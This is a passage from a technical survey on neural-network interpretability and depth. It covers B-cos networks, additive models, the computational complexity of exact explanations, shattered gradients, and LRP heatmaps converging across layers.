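Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, addressed both problems by changing the network. An ordinary unit without a bias computes w · x, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to length one, written ŵ, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

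B-cos(x) = (ŵ · x) × |cos θ|^(B−1)

With B = 1 the unit is linear. With B = 2, a typical choice, it responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, and the weights (1, 0), the ordinary weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

The cosine makes the unit nonlinear, but for any one input it is just a number, which is why the whole network collapses:

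1. For a given input, compute the cosine factor of every unit in the first layer.
2. Multiply each unit's weights by its factor. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 gives 1.8 as before. The first layer is now an ordinary matrix, W₁, that gives exactly the right output for this input.
3. Treat the next layer in the same way, with the first layer's output as its input, and continue to layer L.
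4. Multiply the matrices together. The network's output is W_L … W₂W₁x, or W(x)x for short.
5. Multiply each weight in W(x) by the value of its feature. The products are the features' contributions, and they add up exactly to the score.

For instance, if the second layer multiplies the 1.8 by an effective weight of 0.5, the first feature has a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 along this path and contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Further layers only add more matrices to the product, so the summary is as exact for a network with 150 layers as for one with two.

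Böhle and colleagues rely on training to make the weights readable, because exactness alone would not. A B-cos unit cannot output more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights line up perfectly with the input. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. The resulting weights, plotted in colour, often look like the object in the photograph.

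### What the exact summary costs

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, converted many standard designs and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | B-cos version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.7 | 69.8 |
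| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.1 | 75.8 |

Most of the convolutional networks lose between 0.2 and 2 percentage points. The loss is much greater for the smallest transformer and for ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose ordinary version benefits from a training procedure other researchers had tuned for it. The large transformer loses less than a point.

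Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from giving up biases. The B-cos versions did about as well as ordinary convolutional networks that were also trained without biases, or better. Keeping the biases but leaving them out of the explanation would not have worked, because in some small networks trained with biases, they accounted for most of the gap between the two highest class scores. The explanation would have missed the main reason for the prediction.

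Choosing B also involves a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4% as B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, but the explanations became better at locating the right object.

To measure how well explanation maps locate objects, Böhle and colleagues arranged photographs of nine classes in a three-by-three grid and checked how much of the positive evidence for each class fell in the right square. A map that spread its evidence evenly would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-18 scored 86.9%, and the B-cos ResNet-152, with more than eight times as many layers, scored 91.3%. Integrated Gradients scored about 23% and 27% on the ordinary versions of the two networks. The test measures only localisation, so a map that correctly showed a little evidence outside the right square would score lower. Still, localisation in these maps did not get worse as the networks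 got deeper.

The design has other drawbacks. In 2022 Böhle and colleagues reported that B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size. The summary is also slightly incomplete for the vision transformers, which add a learned code for each patch's position. These codes contribute to the score but don't belong to any pixel.

The original B-cos networks also had to be trained from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars for the largest models. Arya and colleagues noticed that an ordinary ReLU network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, so they took trained networks, removed the biases, raised B to 2 and trained them a little further. For a DenseNet-121, this was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos version from scratch to the same accuracy, and for a small vision transformer it was 9 times faster. The converted networks were often more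 accurate than those trained from scratch.

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) presents a recent version for graphs such as molecules, in which each atom is a node and each layer passes information between neighbouring atoms. Every prediction splits exactly into contributions from each feature of each atom. The proof requires the network to add up the information from neighbours, so it does not cover graph networks that take the largest value instead.

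Groß and colleagues ran one of their tests on molecules that contain a benzene ring with two halogen atoms. The class depends on which halogen is present and where the two atoms sit on the ring, so the eight atoms that matter are known in advance. Across this and other benchmarks where the relevant nodes are known, they report small losses in accuracy and explanations that matched those nodes better than Integrated Gradients did. They also note that B-cos networks are competitive on language tasks.

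### Adding up separate networks

Another way to get an exact summary is to apply deep networks to separate pieces of the input and combine their results only by adding them. A BagNet, for example, applies the same deep network to many small patches of an image, scores each patch for every class, and averages the scores. A patch's contribution to a class is then its score for that class divided by the number of patches, so no post-hoc method is needed to estimate it.

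The drawback is that a BagNet cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. It can recognise a beak and a feather, but it cannot check that they are in the right places. If someone cut a photograph into patches and shuffled them, each patch would keep its score, so the average would be the same (apart from patches that straddle a cut). It is also unclear why a patch gets its score, because a patch of 30 by 30 colour pixels has 2,700 input values and the network that scores it is as opaque as any other.

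Neural additive models avoid this last problem by making the pieces as small as possible. They give every feature its own network and compute

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + b

Each fᵢ may have many layers, but it has only one input, so a person can plot it as a curve and see what the model does with every possible value of that input. The insurance model by Laub and colleagues belongs to this family.

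These models give up interactions between features. The basic version cannot represent parity even with two attributes. Its score would have to be high when exactly one attribute is true, so both f₁(1) + f₂(0) and f₁(0) + f₂(1) must be high. The score would have to be low when both or neither are true, so f₁(1) + f₂(1) and f₁(0) + f₂(0) must be low. This is impossible because the two high scores have the same sum as the two low scores, f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). Adding a network that takes both attributes as input solves this case, but a model with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and few people could read all those plots.

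*Compositional Function Networks* (Li, 2026) describes a model meant to allow interactions while keeping its parts readable. The model is built from familiar functions, such as polynomials, sine waves and bell curves, which it can add, multiply, feed into one another or switch between. To fit y = sin(x) + x², for example, it could learn a sine wave of height 1 and a polynomial with a coefficient of 1 on x², and a person could read the formula from its parameters.

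Li reports 96.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and better results than Explainable Boosting Machines, a leading kind of additive model. The image result is weaker evidence for readability. Li's deep image architecture uses convolutional layers with learned filters, the main component of ordinary image networks, and naming each block does not explain what hundreds of filters do together.

### How much an exact summary explains

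Even a perfect explanation of one prediction may not let people predict what the network will do with another input. Lipton makes this complaint about gradient maps, which can change completely when a single pixel changes, whereas a linear model's weights apply to every input. The same complaint applies to B-cos networks, because W(x) depends on x. Someone who has studied the network's linear summaries for a thousand photographs has seen a thousand different linear models, none of which is guaranteed to hold for the next photograph.

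Exactness alone is easy to achieve. For any function f and any nonzero input x, the weights W(x) = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² give exactly f(x) when multiplied by x. This summary is useless, however, because it credits each feature in proportion to its squared value, whatever the function does. B-cos summaries are much better because they consist of the network's own weights, layer by layer, and training has pushed those weights towards patterns that people can recognise.

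These summaries still leave something out, as the example with the input (3, 4) and the weights (1, 0) shows. The summary credits the unit's entire output of 1.8 to the first feature, because the second has a weight of zero. But if the second feature were 0 instead of 4, the cosine would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. The second feature therefore lowered the output by 1.2, which the summary doesn't show. The arithmetic is correct, but the summary treats the cosine factors as fixed, so it describes how the unit's weights combined for this input, not what would happen if the input changed.

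In 2023, Böhle and colleagues found that in some of their networks, including a ResNet-18, the explanations for every class highlighted the edges of the image. The maps were correct. The networks had learned to add a large positive amount to all classes from the edges, which are always there, and then to use the object to subtract from the wrong classes. In effect, they had rebuilt the biases that the design had removed. The exact maps revealed the odd behaviour, but the researchers understood it only after they subtracted the average explanation across classes. They changed the training targets so that the networks would use positive evidence instead.

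Exact summaries can support that kind of analysis because they also apply to units inside the network. In one layer of a DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found features that responded to bicycle wheels, red birds' beaks and faces with headgear across many photographs, despite changes in size and colour. In the earlier network from 2022, some units responded to watermarks, a possible shortcut. *COMIX* (2025) uses the same property to explain classifications through prototypes. Such findings go beyond a single prediction, but people reach them by generalising from examples, and a unit may behave differently on images nobody has examined.

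The objection therefore applies to some designs more than others. It is strongest against B-cos networks, whose weights change with every input. It is weaker against a BagNet, which treats a given patch the same way in every photograph, although nobody can list all the patches. It mostly does not apply to a neural additive model, because the curves cover every value of each feature. A person who has read them can predict the model's output for a new case, whether the network behind each curve has two layers or twenty.

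## Whether deeper networks are harder to explain exactly

An ordinary ReLU network of any depth is exactly linear around almost every input, so it has an exact local summary without the special design that B-cos networks need. Extra layers do not make that linear formula less accurate, though they can shrink the range of inputs for which it holds. For other kinds of exact explanation, the theorems are mixed. One shows that a particular question about predictions is harder to answer for much deeper networks. Later theorems show that other questions are hard even with a single hidden layer, and one of them attributes the difficulty to width.

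### An exact formula in a smaller region

Take a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂)

At the input (3, 1) both units are on, so the network computes 2(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, which is 5. The same formula holds wherever x₁ > x₂ > 0. Now add a second hidden layer with one unit:

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, f(x₁, x₂) − 4)

At (3, 1) the new unit is on too, and g equals 2x₁ − x₂ − 4, which is 1. Both formulas are exact, and both have a slope of 2 in x₁. If x₁ drops from 3 to 2, f falls from 5 to 3, matching its slope. But g falls only from 1 to 0, because the new unit switches off once x₁ is below 2.5. With x₂ at 1, the formula for f holds for every x₁ above 1, whereas the formula for g holds only above 2.5.

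Extra width can do the same thing, since adding a unit max(0, x₁ − 2.5) to the hidden layer of f would put a boundary in the same place. Sun and colleagues' credit networks all had two layers, but they had anywhere from 11 to 634 linear pieces. The number of pieces is therefore a poor measure of depth.

*Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) shows how to list all the pieces. Each region has its own pattern of units on and off. The three units in g have eight patterns, of which seven occur, but a network with 100 units has more than 10³⁰ patterns. Many of them cannot occur, and the algorithm discards these early where it can. Even so, its running time grew exponentially with the number of units on small networks with random weights, which were its worst case. It took nearly 100 seconds for a network with six units in the first hidden layer, five in the second and a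 third layer of fixed width.

With the full list, they can rewrite any deep ReLU network as one with three hidden layers that computes the same function:

1. The first layer passes on the input and checks it against every boundary between regions.
2. The second layer has a unit for each region, which outputs zero only if the input lies in that region.
3. The third layer computes every region's linear formula and subtracts infinity from all of them except the right one.

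The new network is shallow but may be extremely wide, since its third layer needs two units per region for each output. Its infinite weights also rule out ordinary training. *From Deep to Shallow* (2017) gives a related conversion to a network with a single hidden layer and an output layer that takes maxima, but the number of units also grows rapidly. Either conversion would be very little help in understanding a network with a million regions. The number of layers reflects how a network organises its computation, but a deep network and a shallow one can compute the same function.

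### What the local formula leaves out

Some exact explanations, such as Shapley values, depend on what the network does outside the region around the input. Computing Shapley values for f at (3, 1), with absent features set to zero, requires three more outputs: f(3, 0) = 6, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(0, 0) = 0. The Shapley value of x₁ is ½[(6 − 0) + (5 − 1)] = 5, and that of x₂ is ½[(1 − 0) + (5 − 6)] = 0. The local formula instead gives contributions of 6 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The two explanations differ because at (0, 1) the local formula gives −1 and the network outputs 1.

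Villani and Schoots avoid this by replacing absent features only with values from the same region. Each Shapley value is then the feature's local weight times the difference between its value and its average in the region, which takes almost no time to compute. This works only if inputs that combine original and replacement values stay in the region, and they may not. For example, (3, 2) and (1, 0.5) both lie in the region where f equals 2x₁ − x₂, but combining x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 2 gives an input outside it. The method also compares an input only with others in its region, which may be very similar to it if the region is small.

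### How hard it is to answer questions about a prediction

If an explanation depends on the network's behaviour on many other inputs, the time needed to compute it becomes important. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if a given question about its predictions is computationally easier to answer. They use this formal definition to test popular beliefs about which models are interpretable, and don't claim that it is the right one.

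Their models have inputs and outputs that are all 0 or 1. They consider three main questions:

- **Minimum change:** can someone reverse the prediction by flipping at most k features?
- **Sufficient reason:** do k or fewer features guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take?
- **Counting completions:** if some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a positive prediction?

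Suppose a perceptron, which is a linear model with a yes-or-no output, approves a loan if 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ is at least 4. An applicant has all three features, for a total of 6. Flipping x₁ alone lowers the total to 3, so one change is enough to reverse the decision. Together, x₁ and x₂ are a sufficient reason for approval because they guarantee a total of at least 5. No single feature is sufficient. If x₁ is fixed at 1, three of the four ways to fill in x₂ and x₃ lead to approval.

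To find minimum changes and sufficient reasons for a perceptron, a program only has to rank the features by how much they support the prediction and check the top k. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for counting. These are the results for all three kinds of model, including the simpler question of whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer ReLU networks |
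|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing branches to merge. "Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No polynomial algorithm is known for the other classes, and most researchers believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

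The table mostly supports the common view that linear models and trees are easier to explain than neural networks. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev can still explain trees quickly because they look for a reason from which no feature can be removed, which may not be the smallest one. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), which studies models from decision trees to ensembles of them, also concludes that even models designed to be interpretable can take exponential time to explain.

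Counting completions is in the same complexity class for perceptrons and multilayer networks, but in practice it is easier for perceptrons. If a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, a program can count the completions quickly. Otherwise, it can still approximate the count in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer networks in general.

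Multilayer networks are hard to explain because they can simulate any logical circuit, as Barceló and colleagues show. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes AND. Combining them gives OR. A program that could answer every question about such networks could therefore answer the same questions about logical formulas, including how many true/false assignments satisfy a formula, the standard example of a #P-complete problem.

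These complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. The minimum-change question is already NP-hard for networks with a few layers, and it remains in NP for networks of any depth. The other hardness results also apply to networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

### Six layers against 36

To compare depths, Barceló and colleagues use parameterised complexity, which asks whether a hard problem becomes manageable when one part of it is small. Two NP-complete graph problems illustrate the difference this can make. The first is to choose k points that touch every connection in the graph. An algorithm can do this in about 2ᵏ times as many steps as the size of the graph, which is a factor of 1,024 for k = 10. The second is to find k points that are all connected to one another. For k = 10 in a graph of 1,000 points, checking every group would take more than 10²³ checks,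 and researchers believe that no algorithm can confine the rapid growth in running time to k.

For the minimum-change question, k is the number of features that someone may flip. Barceló and colleagues place the question in a series of classes called W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, which correspond closely to increasingly deep circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Proposition 11 of their paper states that, for every t ≥ 1, the minimum-change question for networks with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as every problem in W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7].

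With six layers (five hidden layers and the output layer), t is 1, so the question belongs to W(Maj)[10]. With 36 layers (35 hidden layers and the output layer), t is 11, so the question is at least as hard as everything in W(Maj)[11]. If W(Maj)[11] contains problems that are not in W(Maj)[10], as researchers assume, the question is strictly harder for 36 layers than for six.

Proposition 12 extends this to other depths. A network with 3t + 3 layers has an upper limit of 3t + 7, so the deeper network needs a lower limit of at least 3t + 8. By Proposition 11, that takes 3(3t + 8) + 3 = 9t + 27 layers. After the comparison of six layers with 36, the next is therefore nine layers with 45.

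The theorem doesn't show that every extra layer makes a network harder to explain. The limits are 1 and 10 for six layers and 2 and 13 for nine, so the ranges overlap and the question might be equally hard for both. The theorem also doesn't compare readable networks with unreadable ones, since five hidden layers are already far too many for most people to follow.

The theorem is also limited to the minimum-change question and to inputs of 0 or 1. The number of digits in each weight may grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of neurons. The theorem relies on the unproved assumption that the classes keep getting harder. Most importantly, it concerns the worst case. If the assumption is true, some 36-layer networks must be very hard to explain, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for features of models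 that better predict difficulty in practice.

This is still the most direct theoretical support for the shallow-model argument. It shows that great depth can add difficulty beyond what the first few layers cause, for at least one reasonable question about predictions.

### Stacking exact explanations

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) describes shallow and deep networks that produce their own Shapley values. They are built from small neural networks that each depend on only a few features, usually two to four. With two features, a program can compute the exact Shapley values in four evaluations, using a reference value for any absent feature.

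Wang and colleagues prove that their shallow network's explanations are exact. This is because the network runs many blocks side by side and adds up the results, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its terms' Shapley values. "Shallow" here means that the network has one layer of blocks, though each block may have hidden layers of its own.

Their deep network feeds the contributions from one layer of blocks into the next. The final contributions still add up to the output, and a feature at its reference value still gets a contribution of zero. However, the final contributions may no longer be Shapley values.

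A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a first-layer block computes x₁ + 2x₁x₂, both features are 1, and their reference values are 0. The block's output is 3, and the exact Shapley values are z₁ = 2 for x₁ and z₂ = 1 for x₂. A second-layer block then computes max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), which is 2. The Shapley formula divides this output into 1.5 for z₁ and 0.5 for z₂, which are assigned to x₁ and x₂.

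For the whole network, the right answer is 1 for each feature, because the output is zero if either is absent. The second block's calculation gives a different answer because it removes x₂ by setting z₂ to zero while leaving z₁ at 2. If x₂ were really absent, z₁ would be only 1, since part of it comes from the interaction between the two features. The combined result is therefore inexact, even though each block's own calculation is exact.

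Wang and colleagues measured these errors after training. On a yeast protein dataset with eight features, where they could compute the true Shapley values, the average error was 0.0000002 for the shallow network and 0.05 for the deep one. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the errors were 0.0001 and 0.017. They had to estimate the true values for the breast cancer data, which may explain the shallow network's small remaining error.

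The deep network's errors are larger than they look, because the measure averages the error over the features. With eight features, an average error of 0.05 adds up to about 40% of the total that the explanation divides among them. Kernel SHAP with 77 samples was more accurate than the deep network's own contributions on the yeast data (an error of 0.015), but less accurate on the breast cancer data (0.037).

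On these datasets, the shallow network was almost as accurate as the deep one. It correctly classified 57.7% of the yeast examples and 95.8% of the breast cancer cases, compared with 58.5% and 95.9% for the deep network. For images, Wang and colleagues reported results only for deep versions. One of them reached 82.1% on CIFAR-10, while a comparable convolutional network reached 80.0% and the best model at the time reached 99.7%.

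Stacking helps because it lets many features interact without a separate block for every combination. With 16 features, a shallow network that covers every pair needs 120 blocks. The deep design needs only 32, in four layers of eight, and information from every feature can still reach every other. This design therefore has a trade-off between depth and exactness, but it matters little if a table has few features and pairs of them are enough to predict well.

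### When width matters more than depth

The deep network still has exact Shapley values, but its blocks don't compute them. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies whether another algorithm could compute exact Shapley values in reasonable time for binarised networks, whose weights and unit outputs can only be +1 or −1.

Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer, because such a network can represent the logical formulas that make the problem hard. But if the width is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time no matter how many layers the network has. One method for doing this works backwards from the last layer and converts the network into a chain of small tables, one for each input feature. A program can then compute exact Shapley values quickly from the chain.

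The conversion takes time proportional to Rᵂ times a polynomial in the depth and input size. W is the width, and R is the threshold that determines how many of a unit's inputs must match its weights before it switches on. If R is 3 and W is 4, Rᵂ is 81. Doubling the width to 8 raises it to 6,561, while doubling the depth changes only the polynomial.

For these networks, a deep but narrow model can be much easier to explain exactly than a shallow but wide one, which contradicts the simple form of the shallow-model argument. The result has limited practical use, however, because networks are rarely that narrow. With 100 units per layer and a threshold of 3, Rᵂ is more than 10⁴⁷. The result also depends on the binary weights. Marzouk and colleagues describe their work as a first detailed analysis of how a network's structure affects the difficulty of explaining it.

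With ordinary weights, even a network with no hidden layers may be hard to explain exactly. Marzouk and colleagues cite earlier proofs that exact Shapley values are intractable for a single sigmoid unit with binary inputs, which is a logistic regression. The products wᵢxᵢ explain its weighted sum exactly, but the final probability is not a sum of separate terms for each feature. A doctor can quickly find exactly how much each feature raised a patient's log-odds of disease, but the exact Shapley values for the probability may take too long to compute if there are many features.

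The same distinction applies to ensembles of decision trees. Marzouk and colleagues' fast algorithm covers these ensembles as well as linear models and single trees. Yet *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that Shapley values are intractable for tree ensembles used as classifiers, such as random forests, and for ReLU and sigmoid networks. When an ensemble adds up its trees' scores, the trees' Shapley values can be added too, but this no longer works once a vote turns the total into a class. These hardness results hold even for the simplest version of Shapley values, in which a fixed baseline value replaces each absent feature.

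### Circuits inside the network

Some researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces a prediction with the rest of the network switched off. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the prediction for one input is NP-complete, and that finding one that matches the network on every possible input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

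They then tested whether keeping parts of the problem small would help. The search remained intractable when they treated the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit as small parameters. They concluded that keeping models shallow does not solve the problem. None of the five kinds of approximation they considered helped either.

The list of small parameters leaves out the width of the whole network. If both the depth and the width were small, the network would have few neurons and a program could try every possible circuit. A shallow network can be hard to explain exactly because it can have a huge number of neurons.

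Adolfi and colleagues also strengthened the earlier result about sufficient reasons. They showed that finding a small set of input features that guarantees the prediction is hard even if the network has only one hidden layer, and even for probabilistic algorithms that may occasionally fail.

This is consistent with the comparison between six and 36 layers, since a question can be hard for networks with one hidden layer and harder still for much deeper ones. But it weakens the practical advice that people might draw from that comparison. Replacing a 36-layer network with a wide network that has one hidden layer still doesn't guarantee an exact explanation in a reasonable time, whereas replacing it with a linear model does for minimum changes and sufficient reasons. The clearest gain comes from removing the hidden layers altogether, and for many questions, merely having fewer of them may help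 little.

### Asking for less

Changing what counts as an explanation can help more than removing layers. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the prediction and contains at least one essential neuron, though its other neurons may be unnecessary. One way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons one at a time until the prediction changes. The neurons left just before the change form the circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential.

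A program can find a quasi-minimal circuit in polynomial time for a network of any depth. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the mixed record of existing methods for finding circuits, which often remove components one by one, much as such a program does. These methods are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, so it is not surprising that their circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

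Explaining the whole model can also be easier than explaining one prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares sufficient reasons for single predictions with global ones, which must work for every input. A single prediction can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no feature can be removed, and a program may have to search through them to find the smallest. A model has only one such global reason. For both decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest global reason is therefore in a lower complexity class than finding the smallest reason for one prediction. Linear models are the exception, because the smallest reason for a single prediction is already easy to find.

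*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) extends the comparison to explanations that only have to make the prediction probable. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding irreducible global explanations of neural networks, decision trees and tree ensembles, while the same task for single predictions is NP-hard. Adding a feature to a global explanation never makes it less adequate, so a program can discard features one at a time, and any feature it has to keep will remain necessary as others are removed. For a single prediction, adding a feature can make the explanation less adequate, so a feature the program had to keep may become unnecessary later.

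However, global explanations may not tell people much. Under the strict definition, a global sufficient reason can leave out a feature only if that feature never affects any prediction, so it often includes nearly every feature. A patient who asks why a model predicted a high risk would learn which measurements the model uses, but not which ones mattered in their case.

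## How explanation errors can grow from layer to layer

Exact explanations can take too long to compute, so people usually use faster, approximate methods. Many of these send a signal backwards from the output to the input, one layer at a time. If every layer distorts the signal a little, a deep network could distort it a lot. Whether that happens depends on the method and on the network's design and training.

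### Gradients that look like noise

A gradient makes a poor explanation if it changes completely for a slightly different input. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this with a network simple enough to plot. Its input and output are single numbers, and each hidden layer has 200 ReLU units. They gave the network random weights and computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

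If all the units were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere. With one hidden layer, the gradient at x is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on at x. Increasing x slightly switches on only a few more units, so the gradient changes in small steps and its plot looks like a random walk. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, and the gradient at each of the 256 inputs was almost unrelated to the gradient at the next.

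They also calculated how quickly the resemblance fades with depth. A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over paths that each run through one unit per layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and nothing otherwise. Two inputs therefore have similar gradients only if many of the same paths are active for both. The calculation assumes that each input switches on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs. Half the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so each layer halves the share of active paths the two inputs have in common. After L layers, the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ.

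Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that part of the signal bypasses the layer. With these, the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)ᴸ. It falls much more slowly still, roughly as 1/√L, if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread. The formulas give these correlations:

| Layers | No skip connections | Skip connections | Skip connections and batch normalisation |
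|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 |

Scaling down what each layer adds helps further. If a network with skip connections and batch normalisation multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1, the predicted correlation at 100 layers is 0.7. In a related design, the correlation levels off at about 0.6 however many layers the network has, but each layer contributes less as the network gets deeper.

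All these rates describe networks at initialisation, when their weights are still random. Balduzzi and colleagues wrote that shattering should decrease during training, and left its effect on training as an open problem. They were studying why very deep networks are hard to train rather than how to explain them. The formulas also don't apply to almost identical inputs, which switch on almost the same units. Even for inputs further apart, the assumption about shared units holds on average only with batch normalisation. Without it, the share of units that are on for both inputs rose with depth, which should slow the decay.

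Samek and colleagues applied the finding to explanations. They took VGG-16, a trained image classifier with 16 layers of weights and no skip connections, and fed it consecutive frames from a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score. A heatmap based on the gradient would therefore flicker from frame to frame while the prediction stayed fairly steady.

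The video shows that some of this noise can remain after training. But it is one example from one network, with no shallower network for comparison, so it cannot show that depth caused the noise. A more recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), nevertheless describes shattering as a known property of deep networks that grows with depth.

Explanation methods can also avoid much of the problem. SmoothGrad's averaging cancels much of the variation, and LIME doesn't use the gradient. Samek and colleagues write that some versions of LRP smooth the gradient as they pass it back through the layers, so they need only one backward pass.

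### Maps that barely depend on the class

LRP has its own difficulties with depth. Its simplest rule divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their inputs, and these inputs can nearly cancel out. Suppose a unit receives 5 from one unit and −4.9 from another. The rule divides each input by their sum, 0.1, so it passes 50 times the unit's relevance to the first and −49 times to the second. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) name division by small values as the main drawback of current LRP methods.

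In a ReLU network with ordinary pooling layers, this simple rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, so it inherits the gradient's noise. One popular alternative prevents huge shares by counting only the positive contributions, so that the shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that the alternative's explanations gradually stop depending on the class being explained.

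A small example shows why. Imagine a network with two classes, A and B, and two units in every layer. Going down one layer, class A sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit and 30% to the second, while class B sends 40% and 60%. If every layer below divides relevance in these same proportions, the results are:

| Layers passed | Relevance from class A | Relevance from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
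| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

After five layers, the explanations for A and B are practically the same.

In general, the shares at each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the rule multiplies these matrices together. Each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of them. A positive mixture of two vectors points between them, so the columns draw closer together in direction. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product tends towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer decides between the classes, but it can then change only the strength of the heatmap, not its pattern. The proof excludes a few cases, such as units that pass their relevance to separate sets of units.

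The convergence can be fast. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, the product of random non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, to within the computer's numerical precision, after seven multiplications.

They then tested real networks on 200 images. For each image, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. On VGG-16, the methods that are suspect according to the theory scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one picture, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

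Another test replaced VGG-16's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Several methods still produced nearly the same heatmap after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. These included Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and common versions of LRP.

Sixt and colleagues ran a more direct test without changing the network's weights. They started the backward pass from two random sets of relevance scores and measured how closely the results aligned, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Most of the modified backpropagation methods reached at least 0.99, and the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999 even on a small six-layer network.

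The loss of information about the class gets worse with each layer, as the shallow-model argument would predict. But with this rule, six layers were already enough to make the loss severe, so replacing a 50-layer network with a six-layer one would not have solved the problem.

A different method might avoid this convergence problem. DeepLIFT separates positive from negative contributions but lets them mix again, for example when a negative contribution passes through a negative weight and becomes positive. Its calculation is therefore not just a product of non-negative matrices, and it did not converge in the tests. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP do not have this problem, although they have others.

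Many people use a mixture of LRP rules, with the simple rule near the output and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this mixture made the heatmap respond to changes in the final layers, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. It could not make the earlier layers highlight different details. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not prevent the convergence.

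### What randomisation tests can show

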